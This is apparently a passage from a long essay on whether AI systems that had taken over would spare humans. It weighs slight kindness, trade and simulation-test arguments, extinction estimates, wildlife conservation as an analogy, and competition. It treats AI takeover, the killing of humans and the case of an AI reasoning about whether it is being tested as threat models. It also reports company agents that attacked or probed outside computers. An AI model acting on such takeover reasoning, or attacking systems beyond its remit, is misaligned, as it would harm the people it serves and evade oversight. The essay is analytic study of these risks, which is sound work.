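The decline of horses shows what can happen to workers that still have a comparative advantage but produce less than they cost to keep. According to Our World in Data, there are about 40% fewer horses in the world than in 1890, and about 90% fewer in Europe. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse eats every day whether or not it works, but a tractor burns fuel only while it is running. Feeding draft animals had taken up about a quarter of American cropland, and most of that land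 became available for other uses as farmers replaced them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains why this decline is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage.

People own property and can vote, which are protections horses never had. They can also learn to use new machines, as a farmhand could learn to drive the tractor that replaced his horses. That advantage disappears if the machines need no operators, and property and voting rights protect people only as long as someone enforces them.

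Many of the horses alive today survive because people like them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, says an AI that liked having humans around in the same way would let them live, but that nobody knows how to build one.

### The case for slight kindness

Replying to Soares, Paul Christiano argues that an AI wouldn't need to care much about humanity to leave it a tiny share. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. By the same measure, the gap in the Dyson shell would cost humanity as a whole about $50,000 a year, and a billionth of its resources would be a little over $100,000. Christiano says that most societies would pay far more than $100 for all sorts of goals that don't benefit them, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The Commonwealth War Graves Commission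 spends about $100 million a year, close to a millionth of the world's output, to commemorate 1.7 million dead soldiers, who can give nothing in return.

Christiano uses "slight kindness" to mean a willingness to spend a very small fraction of one's resources on what weaker beings want for themselves. He gives several reasons why AI systems might have it. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have it. Training is unlikely to remove it, because such a small amount of kindness would hardly affect how well an AI did its job. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for treating people well. Finally, minds tend to have many unrelated preferences, any of which could include some concern for others. Christiano could accept an estimate as low as 50% for the chance that AI systems would care at all, but not one as low as 10%.

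The point about unrelated preferences can be put in numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI's values have 1,000 independent parts and each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one of them is such a concern is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If that part controlled a thousandth of the AI's resources, it would have a million times more than the billionth that humans might need.

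But mistreating humans would also take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, someone asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to protecting weaker beings wouldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to having power over others. Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect that people will survive, but little reason to expect that their lives will be worth living.

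If many AI systems shared power, each might also care too little to protect Earth alone. Suppose there are a thousand equally rich AI systems, and sparing Earth would take a billionth of their combined wealth. A system acting alone would have to give up a millionth of its own wealth. If each were willing to give up only two billionths, none would act. If they agreed to split the cost, each would pay one billionth, which is less than it was willing to give. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discusses Tom Davidson's idea that superintelligence could make such agreements possible for goals like ending poverty, which many people care about a little but few will pay for alone.

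### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else would pay it to. Greenblatt, whose notes for Redwood Research estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill, thinks this is an important reason for hope. He has said that his confidence that AI systems would have some reason to spare people comes perhaps 60% from trade and 40% from kindness.

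In the simplest case, an AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens, some of whom might value the survival of species like ours. The AI could keep humans alive, or store scans of their brains, in the hope of selling them. Soares finds the sale of stored brain scans plausible, but says that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually aren't asking whether aliens might later buy them for a zoo.

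A stranger proposal is what philosophers call acausal trade, which is trade between parties that can never communicate. The universe may be so large that somewhere, beyond any possible contact, people like us kept control of their AI. Those people might give some of their resources to the kind of AI that took control here, provided that it spared its own humans. Neither side could check on the other, so each would have to predict, from what it knew of the other's reasoning, that the other would keep the bargain.

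People who kept control of their AI could also run computer simulations of AI systems that believed they had just defeated humanity, and reward those that were kind. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thought there was a probability p that this was a test, and the reward for passing was a fraction r of all the resources it could otherwise reach, sparing people would be worthwhile whenever

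p × r > c

where c is the fraction of its resources that sparing them would take. If c is a billionth and r is a thousandth, p needs to be only one in a million.

These arguments depend on small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. The inequality would favor killing people if the AI thought someone was more likely to be rewarding that than rewarding it for sparing them. Any humans who offered payment would have to come from places where people had kept control of their AI, and there are few such places if people almost never keep control. Greenblatt concedes that nearly all outside powers might prefer to spend their resources on something else. But he says only a tiny fraction of them would need to pay, and he thinks some would because the required payments are so small.

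### What would it mean to care about people?

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. In an exchange with Christiano, he explained that there are many ways to care about what weaker beings want. An AI might spend a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences but not let the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their behavior suggests they want, or what they would want after thinking about it for a long time. Each of these could lead to a very different future, and Soares expects few of those futures to be good for people.

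He also expects powerful beings to change whatever they preserve. People who save a natural environment may alter it to suit their own tastes, and he thinks an AI might likewise replace humanity with something it liked better. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a related danger in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that shares every human desire except the desire for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to argue that an AI able to get exactly what it wanted could ruin the future if it lacked just one important human desire.

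Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. People who find that someone hates their help usually try something else. Humans could tell an AI that they didn't want it to kill them, and the AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human preferences to understand.

This convincingly answers the worry that a kind AI would kill people by mistake, but it is less convincing about gradual change. Soares suggested that people might approve each step of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. An AI that asked permission every time could still bring this about, especially if it chose which questions to ask. The exchange did make Soares a little more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people alive and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them. He has also said that he can't confidently rule out a small future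 for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even around a star of its own.

### A slight preference or a slight share

An AI could care a little about humans and still leave them nothing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI willing to pay one dollar to keep you alive. Air, food and a protected place to live would cost more than that once machines were taking Earth apart.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that a shopper who thinks a peach is worth $5 and an apple is worth five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing Earth meant giving up a galaxy, an AI with a slight preference for living humans might choose the galaxy's hundred billion stars, even if it could reach billions of other galaxies.

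What such an AI would do depends on how much it values additional resources when it already has a lot. Suppose it values every galaxy equally. If G is the number of galaxies it gets and v is the value it places on Earth's survival, measured in galaxies, its total is

G + v

and it spares Earth only if v is greater than the number of galaxies it would lose. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. A billionth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be 20. Now suppose instead that the AI values each doubling of its resources equally, as most people in the happiness surveys seem to value each doubling of income. Its total is then

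ln(G) + v

An AI that gives up a small fraction f of its galaxies loses about a fraction f of its total value. It therefore spares Earth if v, the value it places on doing so as a share of that total, is greater than f. If f is a billionth, v has to be only slightly more than a billionth, however many galaxies there are.

Much of the small-share argument depends on how an AI values additional resources. An AI that values every galaxy equally doesn't become more generous as it gets richer, because it values Earth's resources just as much when they are a smaller share of the total. A huge economy helps people only if the AI's other desires become less urgent as it satisfies them, or if it sets aside part of whatever it has for minor concerns.

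Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He agrees that an AI could have a weaker preference that the size of the universe would overwhelm. But he thinks the kind he has in mind is natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter answered that this describes humans well but is a poor fit for AI systems that learn by pursuing rewards. So far nobody has evidence about what a superintelligence would be like. Greenblatt's clarification makes his claim more demanding, since the AI must care about people in this particular way.

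### How many people would survive?

Greenblatt has made rough guesses at the probabilities. He thinks it is perhaps 85% likely that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody would pay them. He sees around a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. He worries about impatience, rivalry between AI systems, and the possibility that they would never get around to it. On the last point, he notes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that are unlike anything else they do, however little those priorities require. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

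He adds a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, strong enough to justify spending more than a thousandth of its resources on people, and this improves the odds slightly. He ends up with a 15% chance that industrial growth after a takeover kills everybody. Killing people to gain or keep power adds about 5%, and AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition add another 4%. The total is roughly a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so across all cases the expected death toll is about half of all people.

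The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% chance that AI systems would have any such motive. A reader of his notes who accepted most of the reasoning put it at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave about 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens. Replacing 85% with 12% would lower the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%. Nobody has data that could settle which estimate is closer.

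John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, published different guesses in 2026. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which superintelligence never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

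Levin and Greenblatt may define takeover differently, which would explain some of this gap. Counting only the 29% and the 8% as takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the 8% group, gives (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%. If Levin calculated his figure this way, he left out takeovers in which almost everyone survives, but Greenblatt includes them.

Levin also has a substantive reason to expect few outcomes in between. He thinks people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, and would either stop the AI early or lose completely. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, in which usually either most people survive or everyone dies. This is persuasive for a struggle for power, especially if the AI is only slightly stronger than humanity. But physical forces determine how many people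 die in a crash, while an AI that had already won could decide how many to spare. Greenblatt also found some reassurance in how human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, although coup leaders need people to govern and an AI might not.

Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would reason as carefully as these estimates assume. He says that when today's AI systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, and he expects some future failures to look similar. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so used far more of its resources than sparing them.

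## What does the human treatment of wildlife suggest?

Greenblatt and Levin had to guess how many people a superintelligence would spare, because nobody has seen one make that choice. People have made a similar choice about wild animals. No wild animals can defend their land against a modern state, so they have only as much land, food and safety as people leave them.

### What people have taken

By about 10,000 years ago, most kinds of large animals in Australia and the Americas had died out. Australia lost about 88% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms, South America 83%, North America 72% and northern Eurasia 36%. Africa lost only about 18%, perhaps because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters. Researchers still disagree about how much of the loss was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Hunters could have caused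 extinctions without intending to. Mammoths, for example, probably bred as slowly as elephants do, so killing a few percent more of them each year could have wiped them out over centuries without anyone noticing.

In 2023 Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that the world's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, roughly as much as its domestic dogs. Wild sea mammals weigh another 40 million tonnes, people 390 million and livestock 630 million. Wild mammals make up about 6% of all mammals by weight, and about 2% on land. The same group estimates that wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined in around 1850.

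The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* states that 73% of the world's wildlife populations have vanished since 1970. That misdescribes an index kept by the conservation charity WWF, which measures the average proportional decline in the populations that researchers monitor. If a population of 10 animals fell to 1 and a population of 1,000 held steady, an average of this kind would show a 68% decline, although only 9 of the 1,010 animals had gone.

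### What people leave

In October 2026 governments met in Yerevan, Armenia, to review their promise to conserve 30% of the planet's land and sea by 2030. They now protect 18.7% of land and inland waters and about 10% of the ocean, according to UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*, citing the environmental news site Mongabay. If they keep every pledge, they will reach 26% of land and 12% of the ocean, according to the official assessment summarized in UA.News' *UN report*. The land figure may already be higher than the official count. A *Nature* study described in Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* (2026) estimates 26.8% for 2022, extrapolating from countries and territories with about a tenth of the world's land. The estimate includes reserves missing from the international database and places that could qualify if governments and the people who manage them agreed.

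Much of this protection may exist mainly on paper. About 17.6% of the world's land was protected, but less than 5% was in protected areas whose management had been assessed, according to *World must act faster to protect 30% of the planet by 2030* (2024), by UNEP-WCMC and IUCN, the two bodies that track protected areas worldwide. That left more than 70% of protected land unassessed, and an assessment doesn't show that an area is well run. Animals in isolated reserves struggle to find mates or escape a drought, and only 8.5% of land was both protected and well connected. At sea, 2.8% of the ocean had full or high protection, which permits little or no fishing, according to Down To Earth's *DTE at COP16*.

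The world spends about $24 billion a year on protected and conserved areas, or about $3 per person. UA.News puts the amount needed at $100 billion to $180 billion. UNEP counts $220 billion in 2023 for a broader category that includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment. That year, governments spent $2.4 trillion on subsidies that harm nature, the largest part of it on fossil fuels. UNEP also counts $4.9 trillion of private investment in damaging activities. Its figures imply a world output of about $114 trillion, so the world spends about 0.02% of output on protected areas and 2.1% on harmful subsidies.

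Spending 0.02% of output means spending about 200,000 times the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss, yet wildlife is still declining. Wild animals need land that people also want, and conserving 30% of Earth's land is a much bigger sacrifice than leaving a gap in a Dyson shell. The wildlife record is therefore better evidence about the period when an AI economy would still compete with people for Earth than about the time after it had spread through space.

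People have come closest to that later situation in Antarctica, where the land was almost useless to them. They left the ice alone and in 1991 agreed to ban mining there. But whalers killed about two million whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century, because whaling there was profitable.

### Which animals get protection

People protect poor land more readily. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries and found that in most of them the protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. In the sample behind the *Nature* study, polar and alpine regions had the most conserved land, while 51 of about 173 ecological regions had less than 10% of their land conserved. A third of the places that matter most for biodiversity lie entirely outside protected areas, according to UNEP-WCMC and IUCN.

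The link between wealth and protecting wildlife is less clear. Latin America protects 29% of its land, and Tanzania protects a far larger share of its territory than the United States does. Rich countries can pay for rangers and fences, but they gave poorer countries about $16 billion a year for nature between 2023 and 2025, less than the $20 billion they had promised. Growth doesn't reliably make people more generous either. According to the UN biodiversity convention secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), total funding for biodiversity is rising, but domestic spending on it has fallen as a share of GDP. If an AI economy behaved like this, the human share could shrink simply because nobody increased the amount humans received as output grew.

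The people who want an animal to survive often aren't the ones who give up land for it. In Liberia, the government's forestry agency and a chimpanzee charity want to create a 172,000-hectare park for chimpanzees, forest elephants and pygmy hippos. Two other organizations want them to wait until nearby communities can secure their land rights.

A small number of committed people can save a species if nobody else strongly objects. In 1907 the Bronx Zoo sent 15 American bison to Oklahoma to start a new herd. Every European bison alive today descends from 12 animals that zoos and private owners had kept. But such people rarely manage it alone. Public money makes up about 90% of the spending on nature that UNEP counts, so they also have to persuade governments.

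Help usually arrives late, as the table shows.

| Animal | Lowest point | Recent number |
|---|---|---|
| American bison | Under 1,000 in the 1880s, down from tens of millions | Several hundred thousand, most of them raised for meat |
| Southern white rhino | Under 100 around 1900 | About 16,000 |
| European bison | None in the wild in 1927 | About 7,000 in free-roaming herds |
| Humpback whale, western South Atlantic | About 450 in the 1950s | About 25,000 |
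| Mountain gorilla, Virunga mountains | About 250 in 1981 | About 600 |

These recoveries are successes for conservation, but a human version of them would be a catastrophe. If humanity went through what the European bison did, nearly everyone alive would die without descendants and 12 people would repopulate the Earth, yet an AI could truthfully say it had saved the human species.

Conservationists sometimes kill animals they are protecting. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe named Marius because the European breeding program already had enough giraffes with similar genes. Between 1967 and 1994 managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants to keep the herd at a size they thought the park could support. Culls like Kruger's can happen when a growing population lives on a fixed reserve and somebody else decides how many animals the reserve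 should hold.

### Generosity or leftovers?

Optimists can point out that people pay to protect animals that give them nothing. Most people who donate to protect whales or gorillas will never see one in the wild. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also mentions that most societies would pay to preserve the environment. Some animals have returned even to crowded countries. Europe had at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier, although wolves kill sheep and frighten people.

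Pessimists reply that wild animals got what was left after people had taken what they wanted. Governments have found it easier to set aside land than to stop subsidizing damage to nature. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* reports that traditional targets such as protected areas attract more attention than those on subsidies and finance. People can also reduce the protection they have granted, as the European Union did for wolves in 2025 after complaints from farmers.

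Farm animals are the pessimists' strongest evidence. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, which industrial farms typically kill at about six weeks old. Because chickens are useful to people, they are the most numerous birds on Earth, and most of them live short, miserable lives. Soares predicts that farm animals won't stay this numerous. He says people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and the cow population might collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

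The small-share argument assumes that people will be useless but undemanding. Being useless might be safer for an individual than being useful if an AI wanted something from people that it could get without their consent or comfort, such as data from experiments. But pets are useful for their company, and people treat many of them very well. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on pets, around six times what the whole world spends on protected areas. Owners also decide where their pets live and whether they breed.

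Soares has warned that even sincere caretakers could change what they protect. Wild animals suffer a great deal even when people do them no harm. A female cod lays millions of eggs, but on average only about two survive to breed, and most of the rest soon starve or get eaten. Soares suggests that people who decided to preserve nature might first want to end this suffering, which would mean changing predators, prey and perhaps every food chain. An AI that cared about people in the same way might remove whatever it thought made them suffer, including things they valued.

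Commenters on Soares's post disagreed. One wrote that if he ever controlled part of the universe, he would keep some true wilderness in it. Another expected AI systems that had learned from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings, and so to leave people alone without wanting to improve them. But such an AI might also let people die in an epidemic, just as rangers in American national parks generally let sick and injured animals die because they want nature to take its course. An AI that ended the epidemic might go on to interfere in people's lives in other ways.

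### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect AI to trade with humanity are often told that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this reply is wrong about ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, she argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, finding leaks and chasing pests off crops. People can't get this work by force, because killing the ants would yield only some dirt and crumbs.

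Grace estimates that ants could sweep a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 as sugar, so $5 a day might be a fair wage. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the 50 grams of crumbs a small cafeteria might drop. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them payment. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

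AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle won't apply to them. Grace admits that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants have skills that humans lack. But even someone with no skills can agree to get out of the way, which is worth something as long as moving them by force would be expensive.

People also leave most ants alone because exterminating them would be too much work. One of Soares's commenters thinks an AI might likewise take the easiest energy first and never bother with the rest, such as Antarctica's sparse life. Another replied that an AI short of workers would build more. If an AI economy keeps multiplying its workforce, even the least rewarding jobs may eventually become worth doing.

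### How people differ from wild animals

People have some large advantages over wildlife. They are making the AI, and their writing and training shape its motives, whereas wolves had no such influence over the people who hunted them. People can also explain what they want, and for now they have legal rights. An AI would probably know what its industry was doing to people, while hunters may have killed the last mammoths without realizing they were the last.

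In other ways, people would be worse off than animals are. Humans and other mammals all feel pain and raise helpless young, and people tend to give more to animals that seem like them. Gorillas and pandas attract far more sympathy than frogs. An AI would share none of that biology, though one trained on billions of pages of human writing might understand people better than people understand gorillas.

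Some of what looks like human generosity toward wildlife is also self-interest, because people need clean water, fertile soil and insects to pollinate crops. UNEP says nearly half of the world economy depends significantly on nature. An AI running on machines might not need a living world at all, in which case it wouldn't have this reason to protect one.

The recoveries in the table also depended on people changing their minds. Commercial hunters nearly wiped out the American bison, and within a generation other Americans were breeding them to put back on the plains. If an AI could copy its goals exactly into every successor, those successors might never regret what it had done.

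### The life of a well-protected animal

Mountain gorillas are among the best-protected wild animals. About 1,000 of them live in two patches of forest covering about 780 square kilometers, or some 75 hectares each, about fifty times what each person would get if ten billion people divided up all the land on Earth. Trackers follow many of the groups every day. Vets remove snares and treat injuries and infections, but usually only when people caused the problem or the animal might die. Small groups of tourists visit for an hour a day, and in Rwanda each foreign visitor pays $1,500.

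A person treated as well as the best-protected wildlife would have plenty of space, armed guards and emergency medical care. They would have no house, school or clean water supply, and about a quarter of their children would die in infancy. Their family couldn't settle beyond the edge of the forest, because others had taken all the land there. This treatment would fall far below the decent-living minimum of half a kilowatt, although it sets aside far more land for each animal than that minimum requires.

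Good zoos come closer to the minimum. They provide food, shelter and regular medical care, and a 2016 comparison found that more than 80% of 59 mammal species lived longer in zoos than in the wild. But an earlier study found that African elephants born in European zoos lived a median of 17 years, compared with 56 in a Kenyan national park when deaths caused by people were excluded. A person kept as well as a healthy zoo animal might live a long life and never go hungry, but the keepers would choose where they lived, who they lived with and whether they had children, and might kill them, like Marius, if the breeding program didn't need their genes.

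## Could competition wear the human share away?

Even if most AI systems, firms and states gladly supported humans, a few that did not could put everything they had into growing. If that let them grow even slightly faster, they might eventually own nearly everything, and the generosity of the rest would hardly matter. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Joseph Carlsmith asked in the workshop's first keynote whether anyone can compete with "locusts", meaning those who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible.

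### What a handicap does over many doublings

Imagine a locust and a generous actor of equal size. The locust reinvests everything. The generous actor gives humans a fraction e of what it could have reinvested, so it grows 1 − e times as fast. By the time the locust has doubled N times, the generous actor's size relative to the locust's is

2^(−eN)

If e is 1% and N is 100, the generous actor is half the locust's size. If e is a billionth, the generous actor is smaller by only about 7 parts in 100 million.

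N can't grow forever, because resources are limited. Growing from the power that data centers use today to the Sun's whole output takes about 53 doublings. Growing from there to the output of the 20 billion galaxies a civilization could reach takes about 69 more, even if every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way. Growth is therefore limited to about 120 doublings in total. The table gives the generous actor's size as a percentage of the locust's.

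| Fraction given to humans | After 10 doublings | After 53 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 93% | 69% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| A billionth | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

So competition can't wear away a gift of a billionth, but it could nearly eliminate actors who gave 10%.

Competition punishes a promise of a fixed share of output most, because the handicap never gets smaller. A fixed amount, such as 9 kilowatts per person, is easier to sustain. Suppose an actor uses W terawatts in total and reserves h of them for humans. The reserved part stays the same size while the rest keeps doubling. A locust that began with the same total has all of W doubling, so the generous actor's relative size settles at

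1 − h / W

Here h / W is the human share when the support begins, so the result depends heavily on timing. If an actor began supporting ten billion people at the decent-living minimum when its machines used 20 terawatts, the human share would be 19%, and the actor would end up 81% as large as the locust. If it gave them American living standards from the same point, it would end up 18% as large. If it waited until its machines used 2,000 terawatts and then gave them American living standards, it would end up 96% as large.

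An actor in a close race would therefore have a strong reason to put off supporting people for a few years, even if those people were poor in the meantime.

### What a month costs in a race

If a whole civilization delays its expansion by a month, it loses access to less than a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. A single actor in a race can lose far more, because its rivals keep growing while it waits. An actor that pauses for a month falls about 6% behind if the economy doubles every year, and falls to half its rivals' size if the economy doubles every month.

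| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 0.4% behind | 1.5% behind | 4.5% behind |
| One month | 6% behind | 21% behind | 50% behind |
| One year | 50% behind | 94% behind | 99.98% behind |

An actor 6% smaller than its rival could live with that in peacetime, but in a war a small gap can lead to total defeat. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, and a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If two forces fight to the end in this model and one is 6% smaller, the larger one wins with about a third of its units left.

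In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He argues that going a couple of days faster barely helps a society, but can win one side a much larger share of everything. A side fighting for survival might also take the resources that people were living on. He thinks this is more likely than an AI killing people because it is completely indifferent to them and wants what they have.

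Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the competition ends early and people's survival depends on the winner's goals.

Greenblatt thinks a tiny motive to spare people would usually be enough. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says it could fail if several AI systems were in a massive industrial race, couldn't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by keeping people alive. The size of that loss depends on how fast the economy is growing. A rich AI that wasn't at war could absorb a month's delay at Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, but the same delay would be a disaster at one doubling a month.

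A few eager AI systems could start such a race. Greenblatt points out that even if most AI systems had no interest in rapid industrial growth, it would still happen unless they agreed not to allow it or fought to stop it. A race would also push a kind AI to keep people alive in whichever way slowed its industry least. It might move everyone into shelters or scan their brains because taking the time to protect the oceans would leave it too far behind.

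### Firms and states

This kind of competition could begin long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize power. They expect those who resist relying on AI to lose their place to those who don't. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions would lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on people to run its army and economy would fall behind one that relies on machines.

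Until now, competition has often worked in people's favor, because states that needed workers and soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Cultures that badly harmed their own members tended to disappear, because their communities lost out to others. But if machines do the work and the fighting, a country no longer gets stronger by treating its people well, and the money it spends on them could have bought more machines.

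The growth model gives a rough idea of how quickly this could matter. Suppose one country kept its social spending at 25% of GDP, typical for developed countries today, while a rival spent nothing on its people, and both reinvested everything else. By the time the rival's economy had doubled ten times, the first country's would be less than a fifth as large. If the first country instead froze its spending in real terms, leaving its people no poorer but no richer, its economy would end up 75% as large as the rival's. A country might survive that gap, especially if it had allies. The example exaggerates the danger because no country could spend nothing on its people while it still needed them.

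Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could fall into absolute disempowerment if AI systems outbid them for resources, or if businesses stopped maintaining supply chains that only humans used. Some things could still be plentiful if thinking were cheap. A person who could barely afford food might have endless entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters.

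Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, but real people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise set off mass movements and conflict before the technology arrives, and the path to disempowerment might then reverse or branch in ways nobody predicted.

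Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Jedlička is right that this leaves out the many times people have forced governments to restrain powerful industries. But if voters in one country kept people in charge of their economy, they would still face the handicap in the growth model unless voters elsewhere did the same. Social conflict could also make governments more afraid of one another, which would give them a good reason to race.

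AI companies have already faced a milder version of this choice. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, when a delay would harm it least. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training again until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had attacked or probed other organizations' computers, so it had its own reasons to stop. A company can evidently accept a short delay, but it might not accept a long one for other people's sake while its rivals kept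 going.

### Owners who never have enough

Competition can also change which owners control the economy, even if none of them fights or goes bankrupt. In a June 2026 podcast, Patel discussed this with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell compared two owners who start out equally rich. One soon has as much as they want of what machines can make, while the other always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe, and therefore saves more. The second owner ends up with most of the wealth, as the biggest savers do in Trammell's essay with Patel, and the economy mostly produces what that owner wants.

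Patel argued that the same selection would apply to AI systems and to firms run by AI, since the ones that grow will become more common. He also thinks some people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, where it pays for more data centers.

Imas was doubtful. If people had all the capital they wanted, he said, the returns on it would fall and the rich would have less reason to keep investing. He also thinks people rarely want wealth only for its own sake. They want admiration, and past industrialists spent their fortunes on things like libraries. But he had no reply to the possibility that wealth could become so concentrated that a couple of exceptions would be enough to wear the human share away.

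Trammell said such exceptions have existed before and didn't take over because heirs always squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them. Patel added that before index funds let investors buy a small piece of every large company, it was hard even to keep up with the economy's growth, because a small fraction of companies produced most of it.

These interruptions become much less effective when the economy grows fast. At a 5% return, money doubles in about 14 years, so a fortune might double three times if an heir held it for 42 years before passing it on. An heir who spent a quarter of the returns would then have about 60% as much as one who spent nothing. If money doubled every year, the spender would have about 1/1,400 as much after the same 42 years. AI systems needn't die, and people might not either if medicine ended aging.

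An owner who loved accumulating wealth wouldn't necessarily object to supporting humans. If it took a billionth of their fortune, they would hardly notice, and an owner who wanted admiration might enjoy it. Such owners would be a danger mainly in the early years, when supporting people took a larger share, and whenever people had to bid against them for land. An insatiable owner could also be altruistic. Trammell pointed out that someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible can always find a use for more wealth. They might be reluctant to leave a star to ten billion people if it could support trillions of happy digital minds.

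### The race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the selection argument to space. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and thought the same reasoning might apply to our descendants. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that can settle a new star and build more seeds there. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unsettled star, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonies act independently, and their goals differ enough that some race harder than others.

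The average number of new colonies that each colony at the frontier founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has when it launches its seeds, C is what each seed takes to build and launch, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose G were 3. A colony could then launch sooner, or send faster seeds that were more likely to be destroyed on the way, and still replace itself. Colonies that did so would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. The process stops only when G falls to 1. Each colony then founds just one successor on average and has nothing to spare, so a colony that held back resources for anything else would drop out of the lead.

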